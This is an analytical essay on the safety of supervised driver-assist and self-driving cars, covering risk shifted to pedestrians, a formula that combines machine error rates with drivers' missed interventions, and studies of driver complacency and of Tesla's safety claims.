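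Tesla removed radar from its cars and relies on cameras. Lambert suspects that a camera-only system will always have some trouble judging depth, so it might fail to brake in a quiet neighbourhood because of an odd image. A car with lidar, which measures distance with lasers, would almost certainly detect an object a metre ahead and stop. He expects other companies' cars to be better than humans in almost every situation, and Tesla's to be better in some and strangely bad in others.

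The numbers in Lambert's question restrict what "preventable" can mean. If total deaths fall from 100 to 10 while preventable deaths double, at most 10 of the remaining deaths are preventable, so at most 5 of the original 100 were. "Preventable" therefore can't mean preventable by a sober, attentive driver, who could prevent many of today's deaths. Drunk drivers alone cause far more than 5% of them. Lambert also mentions accidents that a human driver would prevent "100% of the time". Taken literally, those accidents kill nobody now, so doubling their deaths would still give zero. His question makes most sense if it is about crashes that even mediocre drivers hardly ever have, so that the system removes most of the ordinary deaths and adds a few bizarre ones.

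One reason to give a bizarre death more weight is that it may be easier to prevent. If almost any driver would have stopped, stopping was clearly possible, so it is harder for the maker to call the death unavoidable.

Another reason is that driver-assist systems can make pedestrians' precautions less effective. A careful pedestrian waits for a gap, crosses in daylight and stays away from a car that is weaving. These precautions work because she knows roughly how human drivers fail. They work less well against a car that approaches normally on a clear afternoon and doesn't detect her. Even if pedestrians as a group are no worse off, the careful ones may be, because some of the risk has moved to them from people who step out without looking.

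According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025), the United Nations rule for Level 3 systems already treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than in a manual car with a competent and careful driver, and it refers to collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, wants to apply a similar test to each crash, asking whether the vehicle could reasonably have avoided it, even if somebody else was legally at fault.

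But Nolte and colleagues note that the same rule expects automated systems to avoid some collisions that a competent human could not. When a person dies in one of those collisions under manual driving, her death was preventable too, because the automated system could have avoided the crash if it had been on. It is hard to see why her family should find that easier to accept than a death that a human would have prevented. The other two reasons for concern remain. The maker should still fix whatever is easy to fix, and the careful pedestrian has still lost some of her protection.

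A supervised car also has a driver who was supposed to prevent the crash, so the maker may describe the crash as the driver's failure. Whether that is fair to the driver is a separate question, and the answer makes no difference to a pedestrian who was hit because neither the driver nor the system detected her.

### A known fault behind a good average

The remaining deaths might also have a common cause that the maker knows about. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that reduces pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a vehicle rolling through a stop sign. They had in mind a real recall, in which Tesla had to remove programming that made its driver-assist system roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

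Koopman has since offered a harsher version, in which every car in the United States becomes driverless overnight and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. All 10,000 victims are children in marked school crossings, killed by cars that were speeding and had just run a red light. He stresses that he doesn't expect this to happen. He argues that "30,000 lives saved" would not be the headline, and that it shouldn't be the only thing people care about.

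This example combines several objections. The victims are children, and far more of them die than before, so this is an extreme risk transfer. The cars also break the law, and in the same way every time. To see what the known fault adds, we can remove the transfer. Suppose 10 of the 60 deaths in the invented country happen because the system runs red lights at one kind of junction, the victims are a cross-section of the public, and a software update would fix the fault.

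The maker should release the update, and someone who cares only about the total number of deaths will agree, because 50 deaths are better than 60. The comparison with 100 deaths under manual driving is irrelevant to that decision.

Koopman and Widen support the objection with a legal argument. Courts judge a negligent act on its own facts, and somebody who has saved a thousand lives gets no "coupon for one free homicide". That seems right, and it is a reason to hold the company responsible for the red-light deaths, but it doesn't show that the system should be taken off the road. A court can hold a hospital responsible for a fatal error it knew how to prevent without concluding that the town would be better off with no hospital.

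The two sides disagree when fixing the fault would lead to more deaths. In *Redefining Safety*, Koopman and Widen suppose that rolling through stop signs at seemingly empty junctions prevents so many rear-end collisions that it improves safety overall. If it prevented three deaths a year and caused one, someone counting deaths would allow it. Koopman and Widen expect that people would still consider a machine that breaks traffic law by design an unreasonable risk, and they think a company that finds the law too strict should lobby to change it.

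This rests on a different idea of safety. Koopman compares its requirements to air and water, since having plenty of one doesn't make up for having none of the other. A system would have to do no more harm overall than human drivers, avoid shifting risk onto any group, and obey the rules of the road unless it had a good reason not to. He rejects giving pedestrian deaths extra weight in a single score, because any such score lets gains in one group's safety offset losses in another's. He accepts the trade-off, writing that saving lives overall is good but that public acceptance will start with systems that save "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" while meeting the other requirements.

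This prevents some objectionable trade-offs, such as a company using the lives it has saved to excuse running red lights. But it also means that failing any one requirement is enough to block a system, however many deaths that causes. In the school-crossing example, taking the cars off the road until engineers fixed them would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year. Nolte and colleagues prefer a framework that allows more compromise. They define harm as damage to things people value, including mobility as well as physical wellbeing, and expect designers to balance them.

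Much of Koopman and Widen's case is also a prediction about what the public will tolerate, and the public could be wrong. *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) lists "overreactions to accidents" among the obstacles. If people would reject a system that saves 30,000 lives only because the remaining deaths make worse headlines, a regulator might do better to explain the figures than to act on the headlines. But in Koopman's example, people would also be angry that companies had left children to die from a fault that everyone knew about.

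### Refusing the system also has victims

If a regulator in the invented country bans the system, 55 people die whom it would have saved, and if the regulator allows it, 15 people die who would have survived without it. Nobody can identify the people in either group beforehand.

Some of the 15 can be identified afterwards, because the car was driving itself when it hit them, and there may be a recording and a lawsuit. The 55 people the system saves never learn that they would have died without it. If the system is banned, they die in ordinary crashes that nobody blames on the regulator. That makes their deaths easy to overlook, but no less important.

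One could answer that killing is worse than failing to save. Many people believe this, and the example shows how much worse it would have to be. If a death that the system causes counts w times as much as a death that it prevents, the system is still worth having as long as

15w < 55,

so w must be less than about 3.7. If the system had instead saved all 100 people and killed 60 others, the limit would be about 1.7. So anyone who takes this view needs to know how many new victims there are, which the crash total doesn't reveal. Weighting pedestrians and cyclists more heavily leads to a similar sum. The system costs four of their lives and saves 44 in cars, so each of their deaths would have to count 11 times as much to reverse the verdict.

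A ban also does worse when we compare risks to individuals rather than totals. It would leave each person who rides in cars with an extra risk of 47 in a million, while allowing the system would give each person who doesn't ride in cars an extra risk of 20 in a million. People in the second group can still reasonably object that nobody is entitled to become safer by endangering strangers, which is also the objection to the bull bar. But if a ban were the only alternative, it would meet that objection by leaving people who ride in cars with an extra risk more than twice as large.

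Manual driving usually isn't the only alternative. Suppose the maker can release a version that slows down more around pedestrians and cyclists. Deaths among them fall to 18 a year. Some drivers find the slower car annoying and switch the system off, so 44 people die in cars, and the total is 62. Everyone is now safer than under manual driving, including people who never ride in cars, so the new version passes Hansson's test, even though two more people die each year than with the original version.

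The maker can't defend the original version by pointing to the 55 people who would die under a ban, because the new version saves nearly as many. Someone who counts only deaths will still choose the original, since it results in two fewer deaths a year, while someone who objects to shifting risk from some people to others will choose the new one. Both would reject a ban, which would lead to about 40 more deaths a year overall.

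## How machine errors and driver errors combine into one crash rate

The crash rate depends on both the machine and its driver. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the two as one system. Part of that system's failure rate is how often the machine fails multiplied by how often the supervisor fails to correct it. They had prototypes with test drivers in mind, but they think a similar approach would suit advanced systems already on sale.

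Suppose the machine makes an error that would cause a crash once every M miles, and the driver misses a share q of these errors. (Missing one includes noticing it too late or steering the wrong way.) Missed errors then cause a crash once every

M / q miles.

### The break-even point

Some crashes happen without any error by the machine. Another car may hit it from behind at a red light, or its own driver may brake for no reason in fast traffic. If there are r such crashes per mile, the combined crash rate is

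q / M + r.

Manual driving with one crash every H miles has a rate of 1 / H, so the supervised car does better if

q / M + r < 1 / H,

which is the same as

q < M × (1 / H − r).

The right-hand side is the break-even share. If drivers miss a larger share of errors than that, driving with the system is more dangerous than driving manually. Setting q to 1 in the combined rate gives the unsupervised crash rate, or close to it.

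A realistic figure for H is 700,000 miles. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) gives roughly that distance as the American benchmark for major collisions, citing Tesla. Tesla divided the miles driven by all vehicles in the country by the number of vehicles in crashes that left at least one passenger car needing a tow. To be comparable with H, M must count only errors that would lead to a crash of about that severity.

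The other figures for M, q and r are invented. Driver studies and tests of the system without the driver's help give some idea of the real values. The table leaves out the other crashes, so r is zero and the break-even share is M / 700,000.

| | Miles between machine errors (M) | Share the driver misses (q) | Miles between crashes (M / q) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 700 |
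| Car B | 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 500,000 | 1 in 70 |
| Car C | 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 7 |
| Car D | 1,000,000 | 1 in 5 | 5,000,000 | Any share |

Only car B crashes more often than a manually driven car, but this comparison leaves out the other crashes, which makes all the driver-assist cars look safer than they are. Suppose those other crashes happen once every 1.4 million miles, half the rate of all crashes in manual driving. Car A would then crash every 583,000 miles instead of every million, which is also worse than manual driving. No improvement in the software or the driver's attention could raise any of these cars above 1.4 million miles per crash.

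### Why a better machine can crash more

Car B's machine is ten times as reliable as car A's, but car B's driver misses twenty times the share of machine errors, so car B crashes twice as often. In general, a better machine reduces these crashes only if the share of errors the driver misses grows by a smaller factor than the machine's reliability does.

Drivers have less reason to keep watching as errors become rarer. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has to prevent a crash about once a month in car A, every ten months in car B and every eight years in car C. Most owners of car D would never have to prevent one.

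Koopman calls the dip in the middle the "valley of degraded supervision". On the near side of the valley, the machine fails so often that the supervisor expects another failure within minutes, and the main dangers are that she tires or responds badly. In the valley, failures are still common enough to be dangerous but too rare to keep her engaged. On the far side, the machine needs little supervision. Car D is there, because it would crash only once per million miles even if its driver slept through every trip. Since q can't be more than 1, inattention alone can't make a car worse than manual driving once M is above 700,000 miles, at least while r is zero.

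Stronger supervision can prevent the valley. Koopman drew it from hypothetical data, using one curve for weaker supervision and one for stronger, and only the weaker supervision made the car less safe than a conventional one. If driver monitoring kept car B's drivers to missing one error in 200, the car would crash once every 2 million miles, and the valley would disappear. Koopman therefore advises test programmes to supervise more rigorously as a machine goes from immature to moderately mature. Most people would probably relax as the machine improved, which he considers dangerous.

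The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), decades before anyone could buy such a car. She wrote mainly about industrial plant operators. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators still have to do whatever the designer couldn't automate, and they also have to check that the automation is working. The designer therefore still depends on them, and their job is harder than before.

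Several of Bainbridge's reasons bear on q. Vigilance experiments had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep watching something on which very little happens. At an average of 40 miles per hour, car B goes 250 hours between dangerous errors. More happens on a road than on a dial, so the half-hour limit may not carry over exactly. People also stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Their skills fade when they don't use them, even though an emergency usually demands more skill than normal operation. It also takes time to understand what a process is doing. She mentions plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls to get a feel for the plant, but a driver who looks up from her phone may have two seconds.

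Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* illustrates this with stop signs. If a system stops at only half of them, its driver will be ready to brake at every one. If a system has stopped at 999 in a row, few drivers will be ready to brake when it misses the thousandth. Suppose the first driver overlooks one failure in 1,000 and the second overlooks one in two. Both cars then run one stop sign in every 2,000, although the first system fails 500 times as often as the second.

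Bainbridge was sceptical of easy remedies for inattention. If the automation were made to fail more often on purpose, operators wouldn't trust it. Plants made operators write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. Plants can send staff to a simulator, but carmakers have much less control over how their customers practise.

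The formula counts only errors that would cause a crash, but drivers also learn from harmless ones. A driver whose car hesitates at junctions and wanders in its lane sees several times a trip that she needs to watch it. Suppose an update to car A removes the hesitation and the wandering but none of the dangerous errors, so M is still 1,000. If the smoother ride leads drivers to miss one dangerous error in 500 instead of one in 1,000, crashes double, even though customers and reviewers would probably call the update a big improvement.

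Drivers' limited experience may also help on the far side of the valley. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) built a similar model of doctors reading breast X-rays with a computer that marks suspicious features. They warned that readers might unconsciously pay less attention if the computer got better, but noted that cancers are rare in screening and the computer seldom misses one, so readers may not see enough misses to notice the improvement. A driver likewise can't tell from her own trips whether M is 100,000 or a million. If q depends on what she has seen, it should eventually level off, after which further improvements in the machine would translate almost fully into fewer crashes.

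A company could also avoid the valley by not selling a supervised system. Richard Hawkins, in the University of York's *Driver assist*, notes that Waymo and some others consider it safer to develop full automation than partial automation that relies on the driver. He finds this hard to judge, because driver assistance that works can make cars safer.

### What the combined rate leaves open

Cars A and C both crash once per million miles, but car C's machine is a hundred times better than car A's. Nobody could learn this from their crash records, because a single crash rate can't determine both the machine's error rate and the driver's.

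The difference matters as soon as supervision lapses. Suppose the driver is asleep, drunk or reading for one extra mile in every hundred, and otherwise supervises as before. Car C would then crash once every 917,000 miles, slightly worse than before. Car A would crash once every 91,000 miles, nearly eight times the manual rate. Car A can average a million miles between crashes only if its drivers almost never lapse, which seems very unlikely for a large group of ordinary customers. A driver who isn't watching misses every error, so one unsupervised mile in a thousand would account for all the errors that car A's drivers are supposed to miss.

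The same arithmetic applies to real claims. Nebot and Berrio Perez cite Tesla's figure of about 5.1 million miles per major collision with FSD (Supervised), which they consider indicative rather than definitive. Suppose the figure is right, and that missed errors cause all of those collisions. M is then 5.1 million multiplied by q:

| If drivers miss | The machine alone would crash once every |
|---|---|
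| 1 error in 10 | 510,000 miles |
| 1 error in 100 | 51,000 miles |
| 1 error in 1,000 | 5,100 miles |

For a given crash rate, the more attentive the drivers are, the worse the machine must be. The machine alone would match the 700,000-mile benchmark only if drivers missed about 14% of its errors. M would be higher if other road users cause many of the collisions. If they cause nine in ten, every distance in the table is ten times longer, but a machine whose drivers miss one error in 100 still falls short of the benchmark. A maker that wants to show both that its customers are attentive and that its software drives better than people do will need evidence besides the crash record.

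More supervised miles make the combined crash rate more precise, but they don't show how many errors the machine makes or what share of them drivers miss. Electrek reported that Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of driving data to achieve safe unsupervised driving, after earlier indicating that 6 billion would be enough. The data may well help train the software. But suppose customers drive 10 billion supervised miles and have 2,000 major collisions. The machine could have made 2 million dangerous errors, of which drivers missed one in 1,000, or 20,000, of which they missed one in ten.

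The same problem affects comparisons with driverless cars. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman cites Tesla's claim that its supervised cars are 5.9 times safer than a human baseline alongside Waymo's claim of 4.8 times fewer airbag crashes. He has many objections to Tesla's number. But even if both numbers were sound, Tesla's would include the effect of drivers correcting the machine, while Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, so Tesla's larger number wouldn't mean that it had the better machine.

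### Which decisions need which number

The risk to customers and pedestrians depends on both the driver-assist system and the driver, because a system error that the driver corrects in time injures nobody. Nebot and Berrio Perez agree with Tesla that an evaluation has to cover car and driver together.

The combined crash rate is clearly the right measure for some decisions. An insurer setting next year's premiums needs to know how often supervised cars crash, not how many crashes their drivers prevented. A regulator asking whether the system hurts more people than manual driving should also use the combined rate, and so should a buyer who expects to supervise about as well as other owners. The average is less useful to a buyer who knows she gets bored easily.

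The combined rate is the wrong number for deciding whether drivers may look away or whether the car can operate without a driver. Those decisions raise q, possibly to 1, and the resulting crash rate depends on M. Koopman describes an apparent trend of people buying advanced driver-assist systems to get home after drinking. Someone who does this in car A, having read that it crashes once per million miles, could be relying on a machine that would crash every 1,000 miles on its own. She would be much safer in car C, but still seven times as likely to crash as the average driver.

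Other decisions need both M and q. If a maker starts selling the same software in another country, or to rental companies whose customers have never used it, different roads may change M and different drivers may change q. If it releases a new version, the old combined rate is only a rough guide, since anyone who tests the machine alone would see the move from car A to car B as progress. Necessary interventions give some idea of M because, as Koopman and Widen point out, a safety problem that occurs with a safety driver in the car might also occur without one. An error that the driver corrects may therefore be important evidence about the machine even if it does no harm.

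### Errors that leave no time to intervene

The formula treats all dangerous errors alike, but a driver is much more likely to correct some in time than others. She may have ten seconds to react if the car fails to slow for a distant queue, but less than one if it swerves towards a lorry in the next lane.

Silent failures give no alert, so the driver has to notice them herself. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) looks at displays that could help drivers of Level 2 cars anticipate them, but a display can only help if there is something to anticipate. Koopman distinguishes limitations, which a driver can understand and handle comfortably, from misbehaviours such as sudden swerving or dramatic acceleration, which may happen too fast even for a professional driver to handle. He regards misbehaviours as design defects and thinks drivers should not be blamed for them. Bainbridge came to a similar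 view about industrial plants. She wrote that if a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, the plant should not be built.

A mix of slow and sudden errors can also make q misleading. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 dangerous errors per million miles. Of these, 990 are slow enough that the driver has plenty of time to react, and she misses one in 10,000. The other ten are sudden, and she misses half. An update then removes 90% of the slow errors and none of the sudden ones.

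| Per million miles | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Slow errors | 990 | 99 |
| Sudden errors | 10 | 10 |
| Miles between errors (M) | 1,000 | About 9,200 |
| Crashes | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Share missed (q) | 1 in 196 | 1 in 22 |

The machine makes far fewer errors, but there are almost as many crashes as before. q is nine times higher, although the driver is just as attentive as before. Someone who saw only M and q would probably conclude that drivers had become complacent. A rising q is therefore weak evidence of overreliance unless the machine's errors are of the same kind as before. Some of what looks like a valley could also come from fixing the easy errors first.

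Safety engineers already assess hazards separately for reasons like this. Under ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, they consider how severe the harm from each hazard could be, how often the car is exposed to it, and how controllable it is. Controllability is roughly what q measures, but for a single hazard.

### Moments that are hard for both

Low sun can blind a camera and a driver at once. If the machine makes most of its errors in conditions where people also see badly, crashes are more frequent than the average error rates of machine and driver would suggest.

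Suppose a car drives a million miles, 900,000 in good light and 100,000 into low sun. The machine makes 50 dangerous errors in each condition. The driver misses 2% of the errors in good light and 20% of those in low sun, so there are 1 + 10 = 11 crashes. Now suppose a researcher measures the driver's alertness over the whole million miles and finds that the driver has a 3.8% chance of missing an error at a random moment. Multiplying this by the 100 errors gives 3.8 crashes, about a third of the real number.

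Strigini and colleagues write the correction as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. If e is the machine's error rate in given conditions and q the share that the driver would miss in the same conditions, then

average of (e × q) = average e × average q + covariance of e and q.

The covariance is zero if the two are unrelated. It is positive if the same conditions are hard for both, as in low sun, and negative if conditions that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A machine with excellent night vision could therefore work well with a human driver even if it made more errors by day. The simple formula, M / q, remains correct as long as q is the share of the machine's actual errors that the driver misses, which is 11% in the example. A q from a simulator, where the researcher chooses the errors and the lighting, may be quite different.

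This also affects which errors are worth fixing. In an invented but realistic example from Strigini and colleagues, nine in ten X-rays that show cancer are easy to read and one in ten is difficult. Doctor and computer together miss 18.9% of the cancers. Making the computer ten times less likely to fail on the easy X-rays lowers this only to 18.7%, because doctors read those nearly as well when the computer fails as when it works. The same improvement on the difficult X-rays lowers it to 17.1%. In the low-sun example, halving the errors in low sun would prevent five crashes per million miles, compared with half a crash from halving the errors in good light.

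## How well drivers supervise, in experiments and in ordinary driving

To work out what share of a machine's errors drivers miss, researchers need to know about every error, including the ones nobody noticed. On a test track they can stage errors and measure directly how often drivers miss them, but only for one artificial hazard at a time. They can't responsibly do that on public roads, so they film ordinary driving and record where drivers look, what they do with their hands and how they respond to the car's warnings. This measures attention, which is only a rough guide to how many errors drivers would miss.

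### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 106 Volvo employees supervise a self-driving car as it followed another car around a Swedish test track. The self-driving car performed almost faultlessly for half an hour, at up to 70 kilometres per hour. Then the car in front swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, and the supervising driver had about three seconds to avoid it. The driver could have glimpsed the obstacle from a crest several seconds earlier.

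| Group | Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 30 | Short briefing | None | 6 steered away; the car braked by itself |
| Second experiment | 16 | Two-page manual | To watch the road | 5 hit the obstacle |
| Third experiment, hands optional | 30 | Half an hour of training | To watch the road | 7 hit the obstacle |
| Third experiment, hands required | 30 | Half an hour of training | To watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 hit the obstacle |

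The researchers told the first group that the car could drive the whole route by itself, but asked them to supervise it. More than a third of this group looked away from the road ahead for over eight seconds at a stretch, and one person was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

Reminders helped a lot to keep drivers' eyes on the road, and nobody in the second experiment looked away for as long as eight seconds. But 21 of the 76 drivers who got reminders (28%) still hit the obstacle. With so few drivers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. Nearly all of them were looking straight at the obstacle, and they crashed because they expected the car to do something. One driver recalled being about to steer but thinking that the car would go around the bag. The drivers in the third experiment had even attended a class in which the researchers explained that the car could not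 detect objects on the road.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) went back to the videos of the same 76 drivers, so their paper helps to explain the first result but doesn't replicate it. After the drive, each person rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. All 21 people who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. The high-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 kilometres per hour. However, drivers already knew whether they had crashed when they gave these ratings, and those who had crashed had an obvious reason to say that they had trusted the car.

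Holding the wheel made no detectable difference. Drivers who had to hold it began to steer 1.3 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers who didn't. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect either way. Pipkorn and colleagues think hands on the wheel might help with a different kind of error, such as a sudden swerve, which a driver may counter by reflex.

It is tempting to put 28% into the formula for the combined crash rate. If drivers missed that share of all dangerous errors, the machine could make only one every 196,000 miles before the car did worse than the manual benchmark of one major collision per 700,000 miles. But 28% is the result for a single hazard that left three seconds to react. The participants knew they were in an experiment, a safety driver sat behind them, and some said afterwards that hitting the obstacle probably wouldn't have been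 dangerous. They may have been slower to act than they would be on a highway. On the other hand, they had used the car for only half an hour, and an owner has months to get used to hers. Nobody drove the course manually either, so the experiments don't show how many of these people would have hit a garbage bag anyway. (Probably few, since most of the supervising drivers avoided it without difficulty.)

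### Takeovers with and without a warning

The same pattern appears in other kinds of work. Victor and colleagues compare their results with Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis of 18 studies from fields such as aviation and process control. More automation improved performance on routine tasks, but when something unexpected happened, operators were less aware of the situation and had more trouble recovering.

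Most experiments on how drivers take over test something easier than the garbage bag because, as Pipkorn and colleagues note, the system usually asks the driver to take over. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), for example, a simulated Level 3 car displayed an alert and made a sound when it met a situation it couldn't manage. The driver then had eight seconds to take back control by pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pressing a button. A supervising driver gets no such warning of a silent failure, but a Level 3 driver may look away from the road, and these participants sometimes had a text to read. Neither a high nor a low success rate in a test like this would therefore show much about supervision.

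Simulator studies of attention resemble the supervising driver's job more closely. In *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (2024), researchers tracked where students and university staff looked and tested what they recognised afterwards. Participants' attention changed during drives of only ten minutes, though the researchers acknowledged that such changes might take longer in a real car. They concluded that partial automation tends to draw drivers' attention away from driving even though they must stay attentive.

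The results of these comparisons depend partly on how demanding the manual drive is. In *Mind the road* (2025), an experiment that recorded participants' brain activity, people spent an hour driving manually at night and another hour with partial automation. To keep participants engaged, the researchers added gusts of wind to the manual drive every 12 to 15 seconds, some strong enough to move the car by more than a metre. An empty highway demands much less of a driver, so comparing partial automation with such a busy manual drive could exaggerate how much attention people lose when they switch a driver-assist system on.

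There is better evidence on whether drivers can safely take their hands off the wheel. A study for the VDA, the German carmakers' association, found that drivers using hands-off systems watched the road at least as much as drivers using hands-on systems. They also took no longer to intervene, provided that a camera monitored their gaze. The association's members sell such systems, but the finding fits what happened on the Swedish track. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for road safety, wrote in a 2024 letter that there was no scientific agreement that hands-off driving is safe. Both positions can be right, because the VDA study only compared hands-off with hands-on supervision, and drivers may miss too many errors with either.

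### A month with the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to volunteers for a month and filmed them driving. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes ten people who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's driver-assist system. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are corrected figures, published after IIHS found errors in how it had coded the original video. The sample was small, and the multiples can sound worse than they are, because 17 times a very small number may still be small.

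Two larger studies followed, which IIHS summarised in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). In one, 29 people drove the same Volvo model in three groups, with software updates between groups. All three groups ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than with it off. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third did not, but its members were already distracted for more than 30% of the time with the system on.

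The other study followed 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot and had never used a driver-assist system before. In a little over 12,000 miles with the system engaged, they received 3,858 warnings to pay attention, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the number of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number that escalated into stronger warnings fell by 64%.

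The video showed that the drivers had become less attentive, although the second figure alone would suggest the opposite. Around the time of a reminder, they looked away from the road more, did more unrelated things and had both hands off the wheel more often than at first. They had learned to answer the reminder quickly and then go back to what they were doing.

Drivers also varied widely. Autopilot locked drivers out 16 times for ignoring every warning, and 12 of those lockouts involved the same person. A sample of 14 volunteers gives a poor estimate of how common such drivers are among millions of customers.

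*Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019), a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, compared experienced users with newcomers using two sets of recordings. In one set, drivers had 50% higher odds of doing something besides driving when both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping were on than when they drove without the systems. Their odds of doing a task that needed their eyes or hands were 80% higher. (The probability rises by less than the odds. If drivers did other things 40% of the time in manual driving, 50% higher odds would mean 50% of the time.) In the other set, drivers were more distracted in manual driving.

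The likely explanation is that the second group didn't trust the systems yet. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, where the researchers worked, describes a learning phase and a later phase in which experienced drivers trust and rely on the systems too much. It warns that this may cancel some of the safety benefits. The two sets of recordings are of different people, so they can't prove that cautious new users become complacent. The Volvo studies are better evidence of that change because they followed the same people for a month.

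Even comparing the same driver with the system on and off has a weakness, because drivers choose when to turn it on and may do so because they want to eat, for example. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, partly addressed this by comparing periods when the system was active with periods when it was available but off, which makes the road conditions more alike. Drivers still spent more of their time on other tasks when it was active. But this design can't show whether the system led them to relax or whether they turned it on in order to relax.

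Some of the growth in distraction over time in the Volvo studies may have little to do with Pilot Assist. In a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), drivers also did more unrelated things as they got used to the car, but the increase didn't depend on whether the automation was on. They may have become comfortable in a borrowed car full of cameras. This wouldn't explain why drivers in the Volvo studies were more distracted with the system on than off. Drivers surveyed in the 2023 study also reported that experience had made them more willing to give up control and more comfortable without close monitoring.

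Together, these studies make it likely that many people supervise a driver-assist system less closely as they get used to it. They don't show how much less closely, or how many more errors people miss because of it. The cars studied are also getting old. The Volvo was a 2017 model, and at the time of the Tesla study Autopilot judged attention only from force on the steering wheel. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety notes that most earlier research used the first Level 2 systems, before makers refined the software and the monitoring.

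### Tesla's evidence on attention and fatigue

Tesla has far more data on newer cars. Its European evidence file covers 513 million lane changes that customers in North America made with FSD (Supervised) in two months of late 2025. In the seven seconds before the lane change, the car had warned the driver to watch the road or hold the wheel in 2.5% of cases, and specifically to watch the road in 0.6%. Tesla concludes that distraction is rare at these moments.

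The percentages are low, but 2.5% of 513 million lane changes is about 13 million. The percentages also count only warnings, so they miss drivers who are looking ahead but thinking about something else. There is no figure for manual driving to compare them with. Some of the 13 million may be false alarms. In the IIHS study of Autopilot, about half of the warnings went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel.

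A second analysis does include manual driving. It uses the cabin camera to estimate where drivers looked in the five seconds before crossing a lane line, and counts a glance at a side window, a side or rear-view mirror, or the screen as a safety check.

| | FSD (Supervised) | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Made a check before moving left | 92.4% | 90.7% |
| Made a check before moving right | 91.8% | 81.4% |

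Tesla calls this "strong evidence against overreliance or complacency". It is some evidence, but not about ordinary drivers, because the data come from 28,307 lane changes in Tesla's own engineering cars in Europe, whose drivers supervise the system for a living. Tesla adds that demonstration drives with untrained people gave consistent results. Counting the screen as a check may also favour FSD (Supervised), because supervising drivers have an extra reason to look at it, to see what the car is about to do. On the Swedish track, looking at the right thing was also not enough to ensure good supervision.

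The third finding is that, on North American highways, Tesla's driver monitoring detected 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with FSD (Supervised) and 1.34 in manual driving, a reduction of two thirds. If this reflects how tired drivers were, it is an important benefit, and it's quite plausible that steering for hours is more tiring than watching.

But the comparison doesn't control for time of day, which affects tiredness more than almost anything else. It covers about 1.6 million miles with the system and 2.1 million without it, a tiny fraction of the miles Tesla's customers drive, so the result depends heavily on how Tesla selected them. Tesla's description of its drowsiness warning also refers to "fatigued driving patterns". If those include drifting in the lane, the system may hide a driver's tiredness by steering for her. The count could also mislead because Tesla's cars have encouraged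 drowsy drivers to switch on FSD (Supervised). When a driver does so, the fatigue event that prompted it happened in manual driving, but the tired miles that follow are supervised ones.

### Forty-three videos

Very different evidence appeared in September 2026. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes a search by NBC News that turned up 43 videos in which Tesla owners were sleeping or not paying attention behind the wheel. People had posted 17 of these in 2026. NBC also found 13 citations issued to drivers in California. One owner admitted to sleeping while the system drives and said that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away".

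The videos show that driver monitoring doesn't always stop people from sleeping at the wheel. They can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because nobody knows how many sleeping drivers weren't filmed, and because videos of sleeping Tesla drivers are more popular than videos of attentive ones. The 43 cases, among billions of miles driven, could be nearly all that occurred or a tiny fraction.

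The videos also can't show that the system made anyone fall asleep. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, an on-road study, makes this point about such videos in general. The driver might have fallen asleep in manual driving too and gone off the road, in which case the automation prevented a crash. The paper argues that whether automation causes fatigue depends on what it is compared with. Using a strict comparison with manual driving, it found less fatigue than the videos and some earlier research suggest.

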